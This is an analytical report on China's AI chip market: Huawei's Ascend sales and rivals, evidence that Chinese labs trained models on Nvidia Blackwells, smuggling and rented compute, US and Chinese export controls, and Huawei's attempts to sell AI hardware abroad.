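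T-Head and Kunlunxin differ from Huawei's other rivals because their parent companies, Alibaba and Baidu, are among China's biggest buyers of AI chips. Together they sold about 220,000 chips in the first half of 2026, almost 40% of Huawei's total. Alibaba is also moving upmarket. In September its chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. An internet company with its own chip unit has less reason to depend on Huawei, which also competes with it in cloud computing.

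Huawei therefore leads China's AI chip industry in sales, but its rivals design their own processors and mostly write their own software instead of building on Huawei's technology. The Next Web expects that, as a result, Chinese developers will have to support several kinds of hardware at once, and no Chinese company will have the hold over programmers that CUDA gives Nvidia. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, offers software that translates CUDA code, which makes it easier for Nvidia's customers to switch to Baidu's chips.

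### What Chinese labs choose

Sales figures don't separate what Chinese buyers wanted from what they could get. In 2024, Nvidia could still legally sell its weakened chips in China, and Huawei was already producing chips in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China that year and Huawei manufactured 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Patel and colleagues later estimated Huawei's 2024 output at 507,000, still only about half of Nvidia's total.

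Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes, as a best guess, that Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips but rarely pretrain large ones on them. Job postings are a rough guide to what labs use, because they may name hardware that a lab is only trying out.

Data on published models support the same conclusion. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, checked what developers had disclosed about the hardware behind its 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* reports that most of the disclosed hardware was Nvidia's, and that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only notable lab to document training on Ascends. However, many developers disclose nothing, and a Chinese lab that trained on chips it wasn't supposed to have would be especially unlikely to disclose them.

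### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a way to work around this lack of disclosure. The group analysed the weights of Chinese open models, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that developers publish for anyone to download.

Before training begins, the lab fills a new model with random numbers. An algorithm generates them, so the same starting value, or seed, always produces the same sequence. A large model needs so many that the chip divides the work among its streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of cores that make up an Nvidia GPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips have 132 of these blocks, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have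 152. The number of blocks affects where each random number ends up in the model.

Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of their starting values. The method uses them as follows:

1. Generate the random starting weights that a chip with a given number of blocks would have produced from a given seed.
2. Compare them with the published weights.
3. Repeat with other seeds and other numbers of blocks until one combination correlates with the published weights.

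Even a faint match can be convincing because there are so many weights. Two unrelated sets of a million random numbers typically have a correlation of about 1 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.001. A correlation of 0.05 would be fifty times as large and practically impossible by chance. Tom's Hardware reports that the match disappeared when the researchers changed the number of blocks or threads.

Six Chinese models released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*: two versions each of DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 family, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, matched Hopper chips. The researchers also tested their matching method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time. For two of the six Chinese models, they reproduced the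 match on real Blackwell chips.

This is strong evidence that Blackwells generated the starting weights and slightly weaker evidence that they did the training, since a lab could in principle use a different kind of chip for each step. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the study as saying that the match "supports, without proving" that Blackwells also did the training. The weights can't show where the chips were, and at the time most of the industry thought that renting them abroad was legal.

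The researchers also estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, but said they weren't confident in their numbers. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* cites sources who said Moonshot used Blackwells belonging to two Chinese companies. Neither company had enough, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers in different data centres.

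DeepSeek is the most telling case because it rewrote its software for Ascends and still appears to have trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwells. Companies that put up with scattered servers and legal risk to train on Nvidia chips presumably either thought the Ascends they could get weren't good enough or couldn't get enough of them.

### Rented and smuggled chips

IDC counts chips shipped in China, so its figures leave out most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that remote access to overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, CNA reports. The estimate came before the November rule, which was meant to prevent such access.

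The known contracts are large. Financial Express cites a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 Blackwells installed in Malaysia for ByteDance would cost more than $2.5 billion. If they are as fast as B200s, they have the computing power of about 82,000 H100s, or roughly 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. In October 2026 Tencent was reported to have rented 100,000 chips from the American cloud company Oracle, but Oracle dropped the deal in November, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites Epoch AI data showing that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, though not all of them were for Chinese customers.

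Smuggling may be on a similar scale to Huawei's business. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Huawei's 2025 output equaled about 580,000 H100s. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the lower end is close to what indictments and investigative reporting have documented.

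Earlier estimates were even less certain. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Trade records provide a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap could be due to smuggling, but it could also arise because customs offices classify the same goods differently.

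Smuggling probably can't account for all the unexplained Nvidia chips in IDC's figures. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, while IDC's figures imply about a million Nvidia cards in the second half of 2025 alone. IDC is therefore probably counting many weaker cards, in which case its 34% figure overstates how much computing power Chinese buyers got from Nvidia through ordinary sales.

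### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

Tencent reported its quarterly results on 18 November, two days after Washington published its rule on remote access. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said cloud revenue wouldn't suffer much because the cloud business mainly runs models that are already trained, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. He added that Tencent's newer models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips.

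Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was less optimistic about training, saying the rule would probably slow development of the company's next model. Tencent's shares had fallen the day before, so its executives had good reason to play down the damage. That makes their admission about training more believable than their reassurance about the cloud, though DeepSeek's results on Huawei's Ascend chips also support the reassurance. Money wasn't the obstacle, since Tencent's capital spending in the quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, almost as much as in the whole first half of the year.

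Alibaba said on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the effects. Although it has its own chips, it still needs American ones outside China. Its cloud and computing revenue had just grown 53% in a year, to nearly 61 billion yuan. CNA quotes a consultant who says Chinese companies still have a lot of untapped demand.

Lau expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run and thinks the rule will speed up the development of those chips. This supports the view that the controls push China towards its own supply chain. His comments also imply that Tencent would have preferred to keep renting Nvidia chips in the meantime.

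### Washington's limits and Beijing's purchasing rules

News reports on IDC's data usually mention both the US and Chinese governments. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half* (2026), a Reuters report on the 2025 figures, links the Chinese companies' gains to Beijing's push for domestic chips after "successive waves" of American controls. The controls and Beijing's push affected sales at different times and in different ways.

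US limits best explain why Nvidia's most advanced chips are missing from legal sales in China. Chinese labs clearly want Blackwell chips, since they rent them, buy smuggled ones and apparently train their best models on them. Only Washington had banned their sale outright. Without that ban or pressure from Beijing, Nvidia would almost certainly have sold far more chips in China, and Huawei would have had a smaller share of the market.

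Beijing's rules explain much of the fall in Nvidia's sales in China since mid-2025. American policy was looser in the first half of 2026 than just after the H20 ban, because Washington was licensing the H200, a much better chip. Sales still fell 44%, and Beijing's restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the H200s it had licences for. Washington was also partly responsible, since it issued its first H200 licence only in February and required each shipment to pass through the United States for inspection.

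By a rough calculation, Beijing's import limits account for 5 to 15 of the roughly 30 percentage points of market share that Nvidia lost in a year, and for more if they also discouraged companies from ordering. Nvidia's share would have been 49% instead of 34% if the 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong in November had entered China in the first half of the year without replacing other purchases. The real stock is probably smaller, because Nvidia's licensed sales came to at most $3.3 billion in the two quarters to 25 October, enough for about 165,000 chips at $20,000 each. With that many, Nvidia's share would have been 39%.

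Beijing's import limits caused a much larger loss when measured by computing power. The 600,000 H200s would have given Chinese companies about 60% more computing power than all the Ascends Huawei sold in the first half of 2026. Even 165,000 H200s would have provided nearly half as much as those Ascends.

Official purchasing rules don't explain every sale of a Chinese chip. IDC lists government agencies, internet companies and telecoms providers as the main groups adopting specialised accelerators. Beijing can order the agencies and the state-owned telecoms companies to buy Chinese chips, but it has less control over the internet companies, which have kept looking for Nvidia chips. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* points out that few buyers had wanted the RTX Pro 6000D before Beijing told companies to stop ordering it in September 2025, so the instruction probably cost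 Nvidia little.

VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call attributes the missing orders for the weak H20 to both geopolitics and an increasingly competitive Chinese market.

IDC expected sales by Nvidia and other GPU makers to partly recover in the second half of 2026. It forecast that GPU sales would fall 9% over the full year, after a 26% fall in the first half, and that the whole market would grow 19%. But IDC made that forecast before Nvidia stopped licensed Hopper shipments in November (Mathur, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, 2026). Chinese suppliers will probably end the year with a larger share than IDC expected, even if Huawei can't make any extra chips.

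## Export cases: Huawei AI hardware outside China

Huawei or its partners have offered Ascend chips in at least six countries since early 2025, but by early December 2026 no foreign buyer had said publicly that it was running them. The claim that China can export its AI hardware therefore depends on expectations, and many people expect Huawei to repeat its success in telecoms.

### How Huawei sold phone networks abroad

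China's leader, Xi Jinping, launched the Belt and Road Initiative in 2013 to build roads, railways, ports and power plants across Asia, Africa and Europe. Chinese state banks lend much of the money, and Chinese contractors usually do the work. In 2015 Beijing added a branch called the Digital Silk Road, which covers undersea cables, mobile networks, data centres and surveillance systems.

The state-owned China Development Bank opened a $10 billion credit line for Huawei's overseas customers in 2004 and raised it to $30 billion in 2009. A phone company in a poor country could borrow from a Chinese state bank to buy Huawei equipment, which cost less than Ericsson's or Nokia's. Huawei would also design the network, install it, train the staff and maintain it. Later upgrades tended to go to Huawei too, because replacing a supplier's equipment across a whole country is expensive.

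Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), from a Portuguese technology site, describes Huawei's recent bid to build AI data centres in Egypt as part of the same strategy. The comparison is strongest for Huawei's offer of a full package. *Huawei Hosts AI Data Center Summit in Egypt* (2026) reports that Huawei has published a reference design for AI data centres in North Africa. Huawei also sells the computing, networking and power equipment for them and already runs a cloud service from a site in Egypt.

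It is less clear that Chinese state banks will lend for Ascend systems, though the exports have political support. The Straits Times describes a Beijing-backed campaign, led by Huawei, to export Chinese chips, software and models together as a "technology stack".

Huawei's AI chip exports differ most from its telecoms exports in price. In DeepSeek's tests, an Ascend 950DT did about a third of a Blackwell's work. If a Blackwell costs $40,000, a buyer who can order either chip should pay no more than about $13,000 for the Ascend, but Huawei was charging about $37,000 in China in September. If Huawei matched Nvidia's price for the same work on the 2,008 chips it offered Egypt, it would give up about $48 million compared with selling them at the Chinese price. A state bank could easily cover that. For 100,000 chips it would give up $2.4 billion, and it could have sold all of them at home for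 the full price.

Huawei could also make as many base stations as its foreign customers ordered, whereas Ascend chips are scarce even in China. Phone networks follow international standards, so a handset works the same on a Huawei mast as on a Nokia one. AI chips have no equivalent standard. A buyer who chooses Ascend has to find or train engineers who know CANN, while most AI developers already know CUDA.

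### From announcement to working system

| Case | Ascend chips | Furthest stage publicly known | Could the buyer order Nvidia's best chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, May 2025 | 3,000 | Announced, then retracted | Yes |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, 2025 | A couple of thousand | Offered | Thailand yes, the Gulf with a US licence |
| South Korea, 2026 | Unknown | On sale, with no buyer named | Yes |
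| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 | Formal bid | With a US licence |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | Undecided | Under evaluation | Yes at the time, with a US licence since November |
| Latin America | None | Under study | Mostly yes |
| Europe | None | No current plan | Yes |

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would run 3,000 Ascend processors by 2026 in a project with the local company Skyvast. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without giving a reason. Huawei said that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. American officials had warned other countries about Ascend chips less than a week before the speech, so pressure from Washington is the obvious explanation, but neither government confirmed it.

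**The Gulf and Thailand.** Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had approached potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. According to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), Huawei had only a couple of thousand processors to offer, all of its second-best model, because it was making too few 910Cs. It completed no deal. In November 2025 Washington approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Gulf buyers could then get better chips from Nvidia than Huawei had offered, and more than ten times as many.

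**South Korea.** Huawei's Korean subsidiary said in December 2025 that it would start selling AI cards and systems in 2026, as reported by 남궁 (2025), in *화웨이코리아 “AI반도체 '어센드 950' 출시 기대”*. By July 2026 it had signed contracts with distributors and was preparing prices and technical training for a fourth-quarter launch, according to 정 (2026), in *화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장*. In late November *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reported that deliveries had begun, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. The range includes both versions of the Ascend 950 and the Atlas 950 system, and the distributors include SK Shieldus, a Korean security company.

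If that report is right, South Korea is the first country outside China where Ascend chips have gone on general sale. The report gives no buyer or quantity, so "deliveries" could mean a few cards sent to distributors for demonstrations.

Huawei's sales pitch in South Korea is also weak. UDN reports Huawei's claim that the 950PR runs trained models 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 at about a quarter of the price. The same article lists the 950PR at 50,000 to 70,000 yuan, which would make the H20 cost $30,000 to $42,000. That is roughly the price of a Blackwell, so the price claim looks wrong. The H20 also reads from memory at 4 terabytes a second, against 1.4 for the 950PR, so any advantage for Huawei's card should come mostly in reading prompts.

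Korean buyers have little reason to care about the H20 because they can order Blackwells. In October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 of its chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. Huawei's best argument in Korea is probably that demand for AI infrastructure is rising so fast that buyers want a second supplier, which is the first argument given in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026).

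**Egypt.** In August 2026 Huawei bid on an Egyptian government tender, offering to build AI data centres within 12 months. It proposed 1,408 Ascend 950DT chips for training, enough to fill 22 of its 64-chip cabinets, and 600 more chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run trained models. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the centres were meant for military, surveillance and other government use.

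The bid is small. If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, they would match about 1,000 Nvidia H100s, or 400 B300s, at FP8. They would also equal only 1.3% of the number of 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install at one site in Inner Mongolia. Stan argues that a completed sale would matter because it would prove that foreigners want the chips and that Huawei can now deliver them.

The US State Department thought the bid important enough to seek a rival one from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* later reported no public sign that the three companies had agreed or that Egypt had received a formal American offer. Xi visited Cairo soon after the bid, and China and Egypt signed a cooperation declaration that included data centres and semiconductors. During the visit, Egyptian officials also met Heka Data, a data centre developer, and an alliance of American developers.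 Egypt had not publicly chosen between the two sides, and it seems to be using each to get better terms from the other.

**Malaysia, 2026.** The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reported in September that the government was again leaning towards Ascend, this time 910Cs for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under Malaysian control. Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI accelerators over American ones. Nobody has said how many chips it would buy. If half the budget went on 910Cs at September's Chinese price of more than 110,000 yuan each, Malaysia could afford about 15,000, over seven times as many as in the Egyptian bid.

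The choice of chip suggests Huawei is keeping its better hardware for other customers. The Business Times reported that the newer 950 line was still in limited production. A government that mostly wants control over its data may accept an older chip, especially if it plans to run existing models rather than train large ones.

In Latin America, Stan adds, the head of Huawei's cloud business is still studying whether to sell Ascends at all.

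### China before other markets

Huawei had no current plan to sell its AI chips and servers in Europe, Christophe Batiard, its chief technology officer for the region, told the Czech technology site Lupa.cz. "First we are focusing on our home, China," he said, calling it a very large market that Huawei has to serve. He contrasted this with solar equipment such as inverters, which Huawei sells in Europe in growing numbers.

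Batiard's account agrees with Eric Xu's statement in September that Huawei couldn't meet Chinese demand and had no plans for large-scale expansion abroad. That makes the offers in Egypt and South Korea look odd. Huawei most likely made them because it gives up little by selling a few thousand chips abroad. In return it gains reference customers, experience with foreign buyers and goodwill in Beijing, none of which requires a large export business yet.

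### American guidance on using Ascends

On 13 May 2025 BIS published guidance on advanced Chinese AI chips that named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS at first stated in its press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, but soon softened this to a warning about the risk of using them.

The guidance applies an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to buy, sell, finance, use or service an item when they know that someone broke export law to make or move it. BIS reasoned that Huawei's chips were probably designed with American software or made with American equipment, and so needed a licence that nobody had obtained. A buyer who goes ahead after the warning can't easily claim ignorance. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse it.

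BIS's reasoning is strongest for the 910C, the model Malaysia was considering, because teardowns have found dies in it that TSMC made for Huawei in breach of American rules. The same reasoning probably covers the 950, which wasn't on sale when BIS wrote the guidance, because its TPP of about 8,000 is above the threshold of 4,800 and SMIC makes it partly with American tools.

Washington can't stop a foreign government from installing Ascend chips in its own buildings, but it can deter the companies that would help, such as banks that need dollars, contractors with American customers and data centre operators that also want Nvidia chips. China's commerce ministry replied in May 2025 that anyone who carried out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A company in a third country could therefore face legal threats from the US for using the chips and from China for refusing them.

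### Security worries

Several American allies have barred Huawei from their 5G phone networks because they fear that Beijing could use the equipment to spy or to cut off service. Lupa.cz notes that the Czech cybersecurity authority's warning about Huawei is still in force. UDN reports that some in the Korean industry expect wariness of Chinese technology, as well as the heat and power use of Huawei's chips, to be obstacles in Korea.

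American suppliers carry a similar risk for governments buying AI systems. The Malaysian project is meant to increase national control over data, and a country might see Washington's power to refuse a licence as a bigger threat to that control than Huawei's ties to Beijing. Buyers such as Egypt may also want to avoid depending on only one of the two countries.

### China's own export controls

In October 2026, Beijing proposed controls on exports of 40 technologies in Announcement No. 48. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, lists 14 bans and 26 licence requirements.

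Two of the proposed licence requirements are directly relevant to Ascend. One covers certain technologies for designing AI chips and memory chips. The other covers technologies for connecting and scheduling more than 10,000 accelerators in a single cluster, if they meet set performance thresholds.

The proposal doesn't cover products made with the listed technologies, such as chips, according to a commerce ministry statement reported by Akin. Huawei could ship 2,008 Ascends to Egypt without a licence for the chips, and the cluster would be far below the 10,000 threshold. It would probably need a licence to hand over a chip design or to teach a foreign company how to build a very large cluster. China therefore wants to sell the finished equipment and keep the knowledge of how to make it, much as the United States sells chips to countries it wouldn't help make them.

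The models that come with the chips fall under separate terms. The proposal covers the core technology of a model that meets any one of these tests:

- developers used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, exceeded the second threshold.

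Models already published openly are exempt, which matters a great deal for an Ascend package because DeepSeek and other labs publish theirs. A closed model above the thresholds would need a licence if Huawei installed it in a foreign government's data centre, but not if the customer used it over the internet. Installing it in a Chinese company's own data centre abroad would qualify for an automatic licence, which the commerce ministry described as, in effect, approval on filing. The ministry also promised extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. The rules favour exports in which the Chinese supplier keeps control of the model.

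The ministry says the rules are meant to prevent misuse. But in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the consultant Ryan Etzcorn reads them as a signal that China will protect industries where it has a growing edge. ChinaTalk puts the chip-design controls among those that mainly protect intellectual property.

The consultation on the rules closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. Only the duty to register exports of the listed technologies already applies. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision that included a registration requirement, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. For now, the rules require some paperwork from Huawei but don't block its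 main export route.

### Will American restrictions send buyers to Huawei?

The American rule of November 2026 gave Huawei its best opportunity so far to sell AI hardware abroad. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also requires one for the UAE, except in deals between approved organisations. Huawei had approached buyers in Malaysia, Thailand and the UAE the year before. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to pause shipments of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

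Days before the rule appeared, Global Times argued that wider American controls could push Asian economies to look for other suppliers, creating opportunities for Chinese chipmakers. This argument applies the protection theory outside China. Inside China, the new rule led Tencent to revise its budget within weeks.

By contrast, Malaysia's first response, from second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan on 25 November, was "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The Rakyat Post reports that the government has told all local data centre operators using advanced chips to follow the American rules. Malaysia was already under pressure because a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips had turned up in Shanghai after a legal sale to a Malaysian customer.

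Malaysia has strong commercial reasons to comply. It approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, about 60 times the budget of the project that might use Ascends. Amir said Western companies dominate the large data centres there, and those companies want Nvidia's chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States also has a clause on aligning with American export controls. But China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, with 17.7% of its trade in 2025.

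The licence requirement also makes it riskier to buy Ascends. Before November, a Malaysian company that bought them could still order from Nvidia without asking Washington. Now it needs American approval for those orders, and BIS could count the Ascends against it when deciding. A country that American rules cut off completely, as they did Huawei, has much less to lose by turning to Chinese chips. The rule will probably help Huawei most if Washington is slow to grant licences or refuses many of them, but after two weeks it is too early to tell whether that will happen.

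### Chinese models don't need Chinese chips

Chinese open models might also help Huawei sell Ascend hardware abroad. DeepSeek has tuned its software for Huawei's chips, so a foreign customer could buy a system with a good model already running on it, without hiring engineers to rewrite CUDA code. That would suit governments with few AI specialists. In its marketing in Egypt, Huawei already promises ready-made systems for government, finance and education, built with more than 20 partners.

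Anyone can download an open Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips. The Straits Times notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. ChinaTalk says Chinese models have won users around the world because they are open, and those users adopted them without buying Chinese hardware. China's success in exporting models is therefore poor evidence that it can export chips.

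### A surplus by 2028?

Some analysts forecast that China will make more AI chips than it needs by about 2028. A surplus would remove Huawei's main reason for focusing on the Chinese market, and prices would probably fall. Lupa.cz compares the AI industry with Chinese electronics, where companies first grew by meeting domestic demand and then won foreign markets with low prices and gradually improving quality. Solar panels followed a similar path.

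There are good reasons to doubt the date. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output with Chinese memory will still be tiny compared with Nvidia's in 2028, and SMIC's co-chief executive expects a capacity shortage that could last into that year. The Straits Times cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan by 2030, about eight times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026.

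China could have spare chips while it is still short of computing power. If Beijing let in large numbers of Nvidia's chips, or if Chinese AI companies cut their spending, Huawei might have to look for buyers abroad. Weaker chips such as the 950PR would probably become plentiful first, because they don't depend on scarce high-bandwidth memory. They would be hard to sell to buyers who can choose Nvidia, but a government that wants to run a modest service cheaply might take them.

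### The American export programme

The US government now promotes AI exports as packages too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies can propose complete systems for foreign buyers, from chips and data storage to models, security and applications. Selected projects can get federal loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. The Business Times describes the broader aim as preventing China from dominating AI data centres as it did telecoms.

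The programme copies much of what made Huawei's telecoms exports work, and American companies have far more chips to sell than Huawei. But the American government can't order Nvidia or Microsoft to bid, as its hurried search for an Egyptian consortium showed. The November rule also hinders the programme by making buyers in several promising markets wait for a licence. It exempts some buyers linked to American companies, which encourages South-East Asian countries to rent from American cloud providers rather than own chips. Governments that want their own systems may find that unattractive, and Huawei is trying to sell to such governments in Malaysia and Egypt.

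### How far the Belt and Road comparison goes

"Belt and Road-style export" of Huawei's AI hardware is still a plan. Huawei has the package and Beijing's political support, and it has made real offers. But the public chip numbers, for Malaysia in 2025, for the Gulf and Thailand, and for Egypt, total about 7,000, and none of those chips is known to have reached a foreign customer. That is less than 0.5% of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Even a Malaysian order for 15,000 would raise the share to only about 1.5%.

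Huawei does not yet export AI hardware on the scale of its phone networks. The forecast that it will do so assumes that Chinese supply will overtake Chinese demand. US limits on memory and chipmaking tools have probably done more so far to keep Ascend chips out of foreign data centres than the guidance of May 2025, since Huawei's executives say the shortage at home is why they are not expanding abroad.
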